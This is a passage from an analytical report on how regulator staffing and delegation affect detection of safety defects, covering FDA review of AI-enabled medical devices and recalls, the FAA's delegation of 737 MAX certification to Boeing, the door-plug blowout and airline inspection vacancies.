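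Sean Boyd, who directed one of the centre's offices until 2025, told MedTech Dive that a new reviewer needs two to three years of training. A replacement who joins at the end of 2026 would therefore become fully productive in 2028 or 2029.

### Meeting deadlines with fewer people

The centre received 21,780 submissions in 2025, 5 percent more than in 2024, and authorised 124 novel devices, up from 120. FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists every review-time goal as "on track". If the 22 percent loss applied to the whole 2024 workforce, submissions per employee rose from about 9 to 12. This is only a rough guide to reviewers' workload, since many employees don't review devices and submissions vary widely in size. Two former employees told Reuters that some reviewers' workload had nearly doubled.

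The timing goals measure when a decision arrives, so a reviewer who overlooks a fault can meet them as easily as one who correctly finds nothing wrong. Finding a fault usually makes a review longer, because the reviewer has to write to the maker and assess the reply. A centre that looked less carefully could therefore meet its goals more often, a concern similar to one raised by the disputed studies of drug deadlines. So meeting the goals does not show that the centre had more staff than it needed.

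The figures also cover too short a period to show much. The fiscal year in the report began in October 2024, more than four months before the first cuts. In the first half of 2026, 510(k) clearances took about 156 calendar days on average, longer than in 2025, according to an analysis by the investment bank BTIG cited by MedTech Dive. Overworked reviewers could have caused the increase, but so could tougher questions or slow replies from manufacturers.

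Lawyers and consultants for device makers told MedTech Dive about changes in FDA reviews that the timing goals don't measure. They said that letters listing a submission's deficiencies had become less detailed and that feedback sometimes felt rushed. One received labelling changes two days before clearance. Another had a client whose reviewers changed their expectations for an AI device's performance a year after giving advice. Some replacement reviewers were more cautious than their predecessors, however, which could catch more faults. The advisers work for companies that want predictable reviews, and they are poorly placed to notice a defect that both the maker and the FDA missed.

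### Recalls of AI devices before the cuts

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3 percent) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these, and delayed or lost functions for 44. The database records the maker's explanation of the fault, so the count doesn't show how many errors came from the AI itself.

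About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. This figure measures when recalls happen, not how many there are, though Reuters described it as twice the recall rate. It may be high partly because many AI devices are new, so any later recalls haven't happened yet and early ones make up more of the total.

Lee and colleagues also estimated the time to a device's first recall, using a method that accounts for the shorter histories of newer devices. They estimated that 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year. Among devices not recalled in that year, about 1.6 percent a year had a first recall in years two and three, and 0.9 percent a year in years four and five. The risk seems to be highest at the start, and differences in device age alone don't explain the pattern. Early failures are particularly relevant to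 premarket review because the product has had less time to change since reviewers saw it.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. "Validation" here includes tests on past patient data as well as trials. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures of AI technology, and they propose requiring prospective tests or clearances that expire unless the maker confirms its results.

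In the same analysis, devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, and these companies accounted for nearly 99 percent of recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push for faster launches. But large companies also sell to more hospitals, so more people use their devices and can notice a fault. The study did not adjust for how many units were in use, so if widely used devices were also less likely to have reported validation, higher sales could explain some of the link between validation and recalls.

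*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found weaker evidence for the same link. It followed 903 devices that the FDA authorised up to August 2024. Makers recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated recall hazard 39 percent higher than those with published studies, but the plausible range ran from 16 percent lower to more than three times as high. There were too few recalls to distinguish a large effect from none.

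Ren and colleagues also found that devices previously flagged by a European tool that gathers post-market safety information had about four times the recall hazard of others, though that estimate is very imprecise too. Reports of people using a device incorrectly may also be a warning sign. This gives some support to having staff read such reports closely, because a cluster of apparent user errors can point to a design fault.

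### Injury reports and a surgical navigation system

The FDA receives between 2 and 4 million adverse-event reports about devices each year. Reuters found that at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 concerned devices on the agency's AI list, and at least 115 of these mentioned software, algorithms or programming. AI products make up about 0.5% of the devices the FDA regulates but only about 0.01% of the reports. This is partly because other products, such as insulin pumps, generate so many reports, but AI errors may also be harder to notice. A broken pump sets off an alarm, but when a program misses a tumour, the scan it produces looks normal, and people may never connect the later diagnosis with the software.

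The investigation's main case was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The device had been on the market for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021, and in that time the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including at least 10 injuries. Most of the injury reports allege that the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes have sued, and one claims that the company set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology.

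None of this establishes that AI caused the injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence of a link. The reports are unconfirmed, and the number of operations using the system isn't public. Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, but the risk per operation would have stayed the same if surgeons were using the system nine times as often.

TruDi would also be a poor example of the effect of the 2025 cuts. Its maker added the AI when the FDA was about to expand its AI team, and both strokes happened before 2024, so if reviewers missed a defect, they did so while the team was growing. The cuts could still affect how quickly the agency works out whether the reports point to a real fault.

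At least 16 reports claimed that the AI in Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the cases and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to how the data was displayed. Either figure could be closer to the truth, but a regulator without technical staff to examine the recordings and the algorithm has little choice but to rely on the maker's account.

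### Who finds defects, and what the FDA stops doing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) that makers began 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The makers identified the problem themselves in 96 percent of cases, and the FDA identified it in 4 percent. The FDA has not ordered a device recall since 1992.

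The agency's staff still matter. A maker may look for defects, or admit to them, partly because it expects an inspector to find them if it doesn't. The FDA's inspectors also sometimes find failures that makers have not reported. In 2023 an inspector visited the maker of a warming blanket for hypothermia patients and found that some blankets had overheated and burned people's skin. The company had never filed the required reports and had no proper procedure for doing so. It recalled the blanket in December 2024, nine months after a warning letter.

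FDA officials told GAO that they often had too few staff to oversee recalls properly. They concentrated on the most dangerous recalls and on the early stages, and often skipped reading makers' progress reports and visiting hospitals to check that a recall had worked. The timing data fit this account, as the average time the FDA took to classify the most serious recalls fell from 45 business days to 32 between 2020 and 2024. But of the recalls it formally closed, 74 percent missed its target of closure within three months of the maker finishing.

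Closing a recall late is mostly a paperwork problem and doesn't mean that anyone missed a defect. The skipped checks matter more, because a hospital might still be using a defective device that its maker believes it has corrected. GAO didn't measure how often this happens, and its evidence that staffing is the cause comes mainly from officials, who have an interest in asking for more resources.

The shortage also predates the Trump administration's cuts. GAO has reported staffing shortages at FDA for a decade, according to its *Overseeing Food and Drug Safety is Getting Harder at FDA* (2026). In late 2024 the inspections office began hiring three more recall staff and arranged for a contractor to support them. The 2025 hiring freeze stopped the hiring, and the agency cancelled the contract. FDA officials told GAO that they considered their existing workforce plans obsolete, and they had not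 worked out how many people recall oversight now needs.

MedTech Dive found that the device centre issued 59 warning letters and posted 110 recall notices in 2025, more than in 2024, and that medical-product inspections stayed at about the usual level. Inspections abroad fell, however. The centre extended its early-alert programme to all types of device in 2025, which would have increased the number of notices even if staff found no more problems. A former deputy director of device inspections said that investigators were working longer hours to make up for lost colleagues, which they may not be able to keep up.

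### Explanations other than staffing

The 510(k) standard may explain more of the early recalls than staffing does. If the law lets a maker sell an AI device without testing it on patients, even a fully staffed office will clear some devices whose faults appear only in use. This would help explain why makers were already recalling AI devices soon after clearance when the centre had more people. The standard can't explain a change in early recalls after 2025 unless the standard changes too. It might, because a new pilot for digital health devices lets companies ask the FDA to waive some premarket requirements while they collect data from patients. If those devices fail more often, the waivers could be the cause.

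The number of AI devices also rose from 1,357 in December 2025 to about 1,600 nine months later, so recalls would probably increase even if reviewers were as careful as before. Researchers need to compare devices of the same age, because one cleared in 2026 has had much less time to fail than one cleared in 2022.

The FDA doesn't review some health software before it is sold. Since 2016 the law has excluded certain programs from the definition of a device, including some that give clinicians recommendations whose basis they can check. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify for that exclusion. Other low-risk software counts as a device but is exempt from premarket review. Hiring more reviewers would not help the FDA find faults in excluded or exempt software before sale, and failures of excluded software won't appear in device recalls.

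Manufacturers can also withhold information. Philips withheld thousands of complaints about its breathing machines and other devices from the FDA before it began a recall, according to an investigation by ProPublica and its partners. More staff to review reports would not have helped the FDA see these complaints, but more inspectors might have found them in the company's files, as one did with the warming blanket.

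### When an effect of the 2025 cuts could appear

None of these sources has data linking the 2025 cuts to missed failures in AI devices. Both recall studies and GAO's recall figures end in 2024. The most direct evidence is the judgement of people who worked at the FDA, such as the former reviewer who told Reuters that without resources "things are more likely to be missed". That is a plausible prediction from someone who knows the work, but it doesn't show that any failures have been missed.

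The delay is to be expected. A device submitted in April 2025, just after the cuts, might have been cleared around September. In Ren and colleagues' study, the median time from clearance to recall was 458 days, which would put a recall in December 2026. A quarter of the recalls in that study took more than 1,092 days, which would put them in September 2028 or later. The true delays are probably longer, because the study could not include recalls that had yet to happen. Researchers also need time to publish. Lee and colleagues published nine months after collecting their data, and Ren and colleagues published almost two years after their data ended. Good evidence on early recalls is therefore unlikely before late 2027, and more complete evidence may take until 2029 or 2030.

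Even then, there may be too few AI devices to study on their own. In the illustrative office from the inspection models, a 22 percent staff cut led to 39 percent more missed defects. If first-year recalls of AI devices rose by the same proportion, from 3.4 to 4.7 percent, researchers would need about 3,500 devices from before the cuts and 3,500 from after to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase. That total of 7,000 is more than four times the number of AI devices the FDA has ever authorised. A study of all 510(k) devices would include enough devices, but it would provide less evidence about AI.

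Recall totals could also fall because the FDA detects fewer problems. The agency itself identified the problem in about 29 of nearly 800 recalls a year. If it now found 22 percent fewer, the annual total would drop by about six, which would go unnoticed or look like an improvement. Raw counts of failures are misleading for the same reason.

The February 2025 firings might offer a better comparison. They targeted new employees regardless of which products they reviewed, so offices that had hired recently probably lost more staff. Researchers could compare later recalls of devices reviewed by offices that lost many people with recalls of those reviewed by offices that lost few. The reinstatements would make the contrast less clear, and the centre hasn't published the necessary headcounts by office. The staff who review devices also help to monitor them after sale, so an office that misses more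 defects before sale may also be slower to spot them afterwards.

A blind re-review could be done without waiting for injuries. Experienced examiners could take a random sample of AI and other software files from before and after the cuts, with the dates removed, and look for serious deficiencies that the original reviewers overlooked. If they found such deficiencies in 20 percent of the older files and 28 percent of the newer ones, about 440 files from each period would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The main obstacle is that the centre is already short of the people best qualified to do this.

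## Accident inquiries and audits: the FAA's delegation of certification to Boeing

Dangerous failures are much rarer in airliners than in medical devices, but investigators study each one far more closely. After the two 737 MAX crashes, they read Boeing's internal emails, interviewed engineers and traced which officials had seen which documents. They did much the same after a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. The crashes involved a design that Boeing's own employees had largely checked on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA itself had certified the aircraft that lost the panel as fit to fly, so delegation can't fully explain what the agency missed.

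### How Organization Designation Authorization works

An airliner needs a type certificate, which approves its design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft matches that design and is safe to fly. The FAA can delegate work on both. It has used private delegates for more than 50 years. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), however, in full use since 2009, it authorises a whole company, which runs a unit of its own employees to act for the agency.

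For a new design, the process works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of the design meets the rules.
2. The FAA decides which tasks to keep and which to delegate. It is supposed to keep those that are critical to safety or involve new technology, and delegate the well-understood ones.
3. The manufacturer's engineers carry out the analyses and tests. Delegates decide whether the results comply on delegated tasks, and FAA engineers decide on the rest.
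4. The FAA reviews the delegates' work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues the type certificate.

The FAA can delegate more certification tasks to a manufacturer during a project. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks on the MAX to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegation on this scale was not unusual. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

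ODA also changed who chose the delegates. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, and a contact at the agency oversaw each one's work. Under ODA, Boeing appointed about 1,500 delegates with little FAA involvement, and they dealt with the agency's specialists through Boeing managers. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve new delegates itself starting in 2022.

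The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) counted 45 staff in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. The FAA commissioned the report from specialists at the agency, NASA and nine foreign regulators. Later counts by the Transportation Department's inspector general were 42 and 47 staff.

That is about 62 delegates per engineer. If each engineer worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing but supervise, each delegate would get about 29 hours of supervision a year, but the engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had kept. The ratio shows how much the FAA depended on delegates to report problems, but it doesn't measure detection, because many delegates did routine work that needed little supervision.

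Boeing's procedures made it harder for delegates to raise concerns with the FAA. A delegate with a concern had to try to resolve it within the company first. Delegates could contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify one of the agency's documented methods for showing compliance, and afterward they had to give the company a summary of the conversation.

### How the FAA missed the hazard in the 737 MAX

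The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move a surface on the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had raised it. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, false sensor readings led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times.

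Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. In March 2016, Boeing redesigned the software to work at low speeds as well, within normal flight conditions. The redesign also greatly increased how far MCAS could lower the nose in some situations, and Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

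In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system, and a delegate approved the plan. Boeing disputes that it hid anything. It told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and described it as new. The committee accepted that some communications did so.

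The FAA therefore knew that MCAS existed, but only some of its staff knew that Boeing had redesigned it. FAA test pilots learned of the redesign in the summer of 2016. The office overseeing Boeing did not, and neither did the group responsible for pilot training, which agreed to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual at about the time Boeing was making it more powerful. That group learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

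Meanwhile, the FAA was handing over work that might have revealed the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the agency first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, which rates how serious the consequences would be if a function failed. The summary arrived too late to influence the design, and the detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files.

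An important one was that pilots would react quickly and correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing had evidence against this, and several of its delegates knew about it. The House committee identified this and other problems that delegates knew about or raised inside the company but did not report to the FAA:

| Problem | Boeing's response |
|---|---|
| In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the condition "catastrophic" | Boeing kept its assumption about how fast pilots would react |
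| MCAS could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had trouble correcting for it | Boeing decided that this broke no requirement and made minor adjustments |
| A delegate asked what MCAS would do if the sensor gave a false reading | Colleagues largely dismissed the concern |
| An alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing continued to deliver the aircraft without telling customers |

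The faulty alert was not critical to safety, though the approved design required it to work. The other three concerns are directly relevant to the crashes. In terms of the earlier delegation formula, the delegates were better at finding defects than at reporting them. No rule specifically required them to report such concerns, which gave them a formal excuse for not doing so.

The FAA had another chance to find the hazard after the Lion Air crash. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that FAA engineers didn't fully understand MCAS until after the crash. They began asking Boeing detailed questions in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX entered service. According to the agency's draft review, Boeing's safety assessment was too unclear for an independent reader to understand how MCAS worked. Managers were still reviewing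 the draft in March when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed, and they never finalised it.

### Headcount, expertise, information and pressure

The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that staff shortages "may have contributed" to too few FAA specialists working on the MAX. The House committee was more definite and described the extensive delegation as a result of the shortage. The ratio of delegates to engineers is not enough on its own to show that the FAA simply needed more people.

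The oversight office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, too few to keep many tasks for themselves. A shortage may therefore do most of its harm by changing what an agency delegates, rather than by making its own reviews more hurried. The joint review recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that a shortage never determines which tasks it keeps. But both inquiries inferred the effect on delegation from the general shortage. Neither showed that the FAA delegated the MCAS documents because nobody was free to read them.

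The joint review found that the FAA had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. The fatal error in the safety assessment concerned human factors. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond correctly, but in the real emergencies they also faced a confusing set of other warnings. One experienced human-factors specialist might have questioned this assumption. Some of the office's technical staff were also new and had little experience judging whether a design was safe to fly.

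The specialist would still have needed the right information. According to the joint review, FAA staff could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the tail surface. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for an older 737. Staff would have found little by spending more hours on that file. But a reviewer who knows the subject can notice that something is missing and ask for it, as FAA engineers did after the first crash. The joint review team believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

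The FAA also relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process was inadequate for new technology in older aircraft models. Boeing didn't list MCAS as significant, so the FAA didn't focus on it. Outside testers of frontier models could be misled in the same way if a developer retrained a model after their tests and described the change as minor. A rule requiring developers to report changes would help only if it defined which changes they must report, or if the testers had enough access to check for themselves.

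In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegates who responded perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the House committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue. The inspector general later cited cases in which Boeing managers pushed delegates to approve work without enough time to review it.

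In a survey in 2019 and 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the FAA's certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff who received the survey answered it, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. The House committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists, on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another Boeing airliner, the 787. In those cases the specialists had identified what they considered a hazard, so hiring more of them would not have changed the outcome.

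These failures also made each other worse. A small office relies more on what the manufacturer chooses to tell it, and delegates under pressure report less to that office. An agency that fixed only one failure might therefore see little improvement.

### What auditors had already warned about

Warnings from before the crashes are especially useful because, unlike the later inquiries' findings, they were made without hindsight. In November 2011 the inspector general reported that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers to enforce the rules under ODA, and that some offices had not dealt effectively with delegates who performed poorly. In 2015, 17 months before the FAA certified the MAX, the inspector general warned about the agency's staffing model in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*.

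The 2015 audit also found that the problems FAA overseers identified were often minor, such as paperwork errors, and could not cause the loss of a critical system. This may be the more telling result, because an office can produce many findings without examining anything that could bring down an aircraft.

In February 2017, a month before the MAX received its certificate, three unions representing FAA staff objected to a planned reorganisation. They said it would cut engineers' role in overseeing certification by 60 percent and rely more on audits after approval, which they considered unlikely to find an unsafe design. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but their prediction was specific and they made it before MCAS was publicly known.

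The FAA was slow to act on these warnings. In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG found that the agency still hadn't introduced risk-based ODA oversight and that its engineers were struggling to combine certification with supervision. By then, Congress had passed a law strengthening staffing in the division that oversees Boeing, according to Airfreight.news' *Watchdog Calls FAA Oversight Still Inadequate After Reforms*.

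The warnings show that auditors could recognise weak oversight without hindsight. But they don't show that weak oversight usually leads to disaster, because the 2015 audit covered the whole delegation programme, and most aircraft that went through it did not have a defect like the one in MCAS.

### The door plug and 300 audits

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Boeing workers had opened the plug in the factory so that a contractor could repair rivets, but nobody recorded the work, so nobody knew to check the plug.

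In June 2025 the NTSB blamed the accident mainly on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA, whose inspections and audits had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how it documented the removal of parts.

The FAA, not Boeing's delegates, approved this aircraft for flight. It had taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in November 2019, and Boeing delivered the aircraft in October 2023. The FAA's final check did not detect that the bolts were missing. Interior panels covered the area by then, so an equally careful delegate would probably have missed the fault too. An inspector could have caught it only by being in the factory at the right moment, or by noticing earlier that workers often removed parts without recording it.

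The FAA had inspectors in the factory. The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reports that they completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, though FAA rules required only 54. Serious production problems continued despite the extra audits. Similarly, doubling the number of inspections in Gujarat did little to reduce pollution.

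The inspector general attributed much of this to how inspectors chose what to look at:

- They mostly picked areas they already knew, and a senior FAA official said that new inspectors often had narrow experience.
- They usually worked the day shift from Monday to Friday, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times.
- They had no record of which processes colleagues had already examined, unless someone had found a problem there.
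- They did not ask for Boeing's own data on which areas and shifts had the most faulty work, even when assigning risk levels to parts of the 787 plant.

Choosing what to audit more carefully matters because inspectors cannot audit everything. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. Even if each of the 300 audits had covered a different one, about 95 percent would have gone unexamined over the three years. Doubling the number of inspectors would reduce that to about 91 percent. Inspectors who knew where work most often went wrong could achieve much more with the same number of visits.

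The FAA's inspectors also had trouble recognising patterns in the problems they found. Of 107 problems with inspection and testing at the 737 plant, they classified only three as systemic and the rest as isolated. The FAA didn't require Boeing to look for the root cause of isolated problems, yet one of these supposedly isolated problems involved faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft it built. The FAA's guidance was vague about how to tell the two types apart, and its software couldn't easily show whether a problem had occurred before, so inspectors had to rely on memory. Turnover makes this harder, because a new inspector can't remember earlier cases of the same fault.

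Sometimes the FAA could have found a problem with a quick look at the records, which wouldn't have taken a large staff. A manufacturer is supposed to carry out a "first article inspection" to show that a new production process makes parts that match the design, but the FAA didn't require its inspectors to review these. When auditors asked for them, they found that only one of seven sections of the 787's fuselage had a complete one. It was also the only section without reported manufacturing errors, though seven sections are too few to prove that the inspections prevented errors. The FAA manager overseeing 787 production had not known that the inspections were incomplete.

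Boeing disclosed about 63 percent of the nearly 1,100 cases of non-compliance that the FAA handled in those three years, and the FAA initiated the other 37 percent. The FDA, by contrast, identified the problem in 4 percent of device recalls. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many of Boeing's cases were minor and recalls concern products already on sale. Still, they suggest that government inspectors on the factory floor can find many problems that the manufacturer hasn't reported.

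### Returning authority to Boeing

In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered before the door-plug accident reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegates' management in a way that reduced opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate against delegates through decisions on pay and furloughs. The inspector general's audit in October found that FAA managers had begun the process of giving Boeing's delegates more functions without knowing that colleagues were still investigating allegations of undue pressure on the delegates. The agency also had no criteria for deciding when to return the powers it had taken away.

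In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, with delegates and government inspectors alternating weeks. In July 2026 it announced that Boeing could issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, because delegates and inspectors had been making similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Over the previous year, the FAA had also raised its limit on MAX production in steps from 38 to 47 aircraft a month.

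Having Boeing's delegates and FAA inspectors check aircraft in alternating weeks was a sensible comparison, and much better than relying on Boeing's assurances. It measured whether the two groups agreed, but not how many defects they missed. Both would have passed an aircraft with a bolt missing behind a panel. Boeing's delegates also knew that the company's authority depended on the results, so they may have been more careful than they will be in five years. A better test would be permanent, unannounced back-checks, like those in Gujarat, on a random sample of the aircraft that delegates have already passed.

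The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, argued that returning the work would let government inspectors concentrate on finding defects earlier in manufacturing. The door-plug accident supports his argument, since the fault would have been much easier to find before workers closed up the cabin. The benefit depends on the FAA moving those inspectors to the factory floor and giving them better ways to choose what to inspect.

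### Vacancies and virtual inspections at United Airlines

The FAA's oversight of airline maintenance is a useful comparison because the agency's own inspectors do the work and the main difficulty is staffing. In his testimony to Congress, *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, Behm (2026) described a February 2026 audit of the FAA office responsible for United Airlines, where 33 percent of inspector posts were vacant. Behm, then acting as the department's inspector general, said the FAA had failed to fill vacancies or plan for retirements, which made it harder for some offices to complete inspections and retain knowledge.

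If the workload stayed the same, a one-third vacancy rate would leave each remaining inspector with 50 percent more to do. In the illustrative detection formula, cutting the hours per file by a third, from 150 to 100, raises the miss rate from 22 to 37 percent. Airline inspection differs from file review, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

The FAA partly made up for the shortage by remotely inspecting some things that an inspector would normally need to see in person. This keeps up the number of completed inspections, but the remote ones are less reliable. The FAA also feeds inspection results into risk models that help it decide where to inspect next, and those models treat remote and physical inspections as equally certain. If an inspector misses corrosion over a video link, the model may give the aircraft a lower priority for inspection.

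Turnover caused different problems at the FAA office overseeing another airline, SkyWest. The FAA had no formal process for handing over work when the office's managers changed. The inspector general found that the office lost institutional knowledge and took longer to resolve violations it had already identified. So turnover can delay the correction of known defects as well as make new ones harder to find.

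These audits describe conditions that should make missed failures more likely, but they don't count the failures missed. They also show that keeping inspection within government doesn't guarantee it will be done well. If the FAA took back all the work it delegates to Boeing and then left a third of the new posts empty, it might find fewer defects than the delegates do.

### The case for delegation

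Few government employees can know a manufacturer's products as well as its delegates do. A Boeing engineer who has spent ten years on flight controls has seen designs fail in tests that the FAA never heard about. Delegates questioned MCAS's repeated activation and its response to false sensor readings, while no FAA engineer is known to have raised either point before the first crash.

The other practical argument for delegation is scale. To replace Boeing's 1,500 delegates one for one, the FAA would have to expand its oversight office more than thirtyfold, and most of the suitable candidates already work for manufacturers. Regulators around the world delegate for the same reasons. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which included nine foreign authorities, concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately engaged.

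Supporters of delegation also point to aviation's safety record. Two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death. Delegation was common throughout this period, so it is compatible with a very safe system.

The record is much weaker evidence that expanding delegation did no harm. Pilot training, engines and air traffic control also affect safety, and improvements in them could hide a decline in the quality of certification. Fatal crashes caused by design defects are also too rare to show a change. If they happen once a decade on average, the chance of a decade with none is 37 percent. If worse oversight doubled the risk, that chance would still be 14 percent, so a decade without such a crash would not rule out a serious decline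 in oversight.

Direct government review can also fail. In 2013 regulators grounded the 787 after its lithium batteries caught fire. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission. This is some evidence that a regulator's expertise matters more than its mere involvement.

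The strongest objection to delegation is that it creates conflicts of interest. The Senate Commerce Committee described an engineer who was responsible both for testing engines on the FAA's behalf and for getting the same engines ready to pass. Knowledge of the product does not justify that arrangement. The FAA can remove delegates who perform badly, but it rarely does. In one case, the delegate's appointment ended more than three years after the agency first had concerns.

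Most of these objections apply to how the FAA delegated, not to delegation itself. The agency could use manufacturers' engineers but choose them itself, speak to them directly and require them to report serious doubts even when a design meets the written rules. It would still need enough of its own specialists to understand what the engineers said. Even this arrangement would be harder to copy for frontier models, because an AI developer's employees would have far fewer written requirements to apply and so more room to interpret them in their employer's favour.

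### The limits of working back from a disaster

Accident inquiries are very good at establishing what happened but less reliable at explaining why, because they begin with a failure and look for weaknesses that could explain it. Any large agency has such weaknesses. In the FAA's survey, 52 percent of respondents across its safety organisation said it lacked the resources and staff it needed, and most of them had nothing to do with the MAX. If offices with no disasters are just as short of staff, the shortage alone can't explain why the MAX was unsafe.

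The MAX needs to be compared with designs whose certification the FAA delegated just as heavily and that turned out well. The same small office oversaw Boeing's 747, 767, 777 and 787, but the inquiries into the MAX didn't examine those programmes in the same depth. If investigators had done so, they might have found equally fragmented documents and equally nervous delegates. That would suggest that luck, or the unusual danger of relying on a single sensor, played a larger part than the inquiries imply.

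Hindsight also makes the remark about repeated activation look like a more obvious clue than it was. It stands out in a report on two crashes that such activation caused, but in 2016 it was one of a great many engineering comments on a project with thousands of pages of documents. A reviewer who received all the comments might have overlooked it.

The investigators also had their own perspectives. Democratic staff wrote the House report. The FAA commissioned the joint review and limited it mainly to the flight-control system, and its members had about five months. The inspector general, whose job includes auditing the FAA, is more likely to recommend better oversight than to conclude that existing oversight is enough. All three found the same basic failures of communication, which is reassuring, but they drew on many of the same documents and interviews, so their findings are not fully independent.

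The FAA could get better evidence on delegation without waiting for another accident. Its airworthiness directives are binding orders to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft, and researchers could check whether they more often concern parts of a design that delegates approved or parts that FAA engineers approved. Because the agency is supposed to keep the riskiest tasks, a simple comparison would make delegates look better than they are. It would be fairer to have experienced FAA engineers repeat a random sample of delegated findings, from aircraft with no known defects, with full access to the manufacturer's files. The share of findings with serious problems would be the first direct estimate of how often delegates miss them.

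## Defect investigations: driving automation certified by its own maker

A company can sell cars in the United States once it declares that they meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, without needing a finding from anyone else. A Boeing aircraft, by contrast, can't carry passengers until someone makes a finding on the FAA's behalf, even if that person works for Boeing. The car standards deal with things like brakes, lights and crash protection, and cover little of how software drives. In July 2026 the Trump administration was still developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

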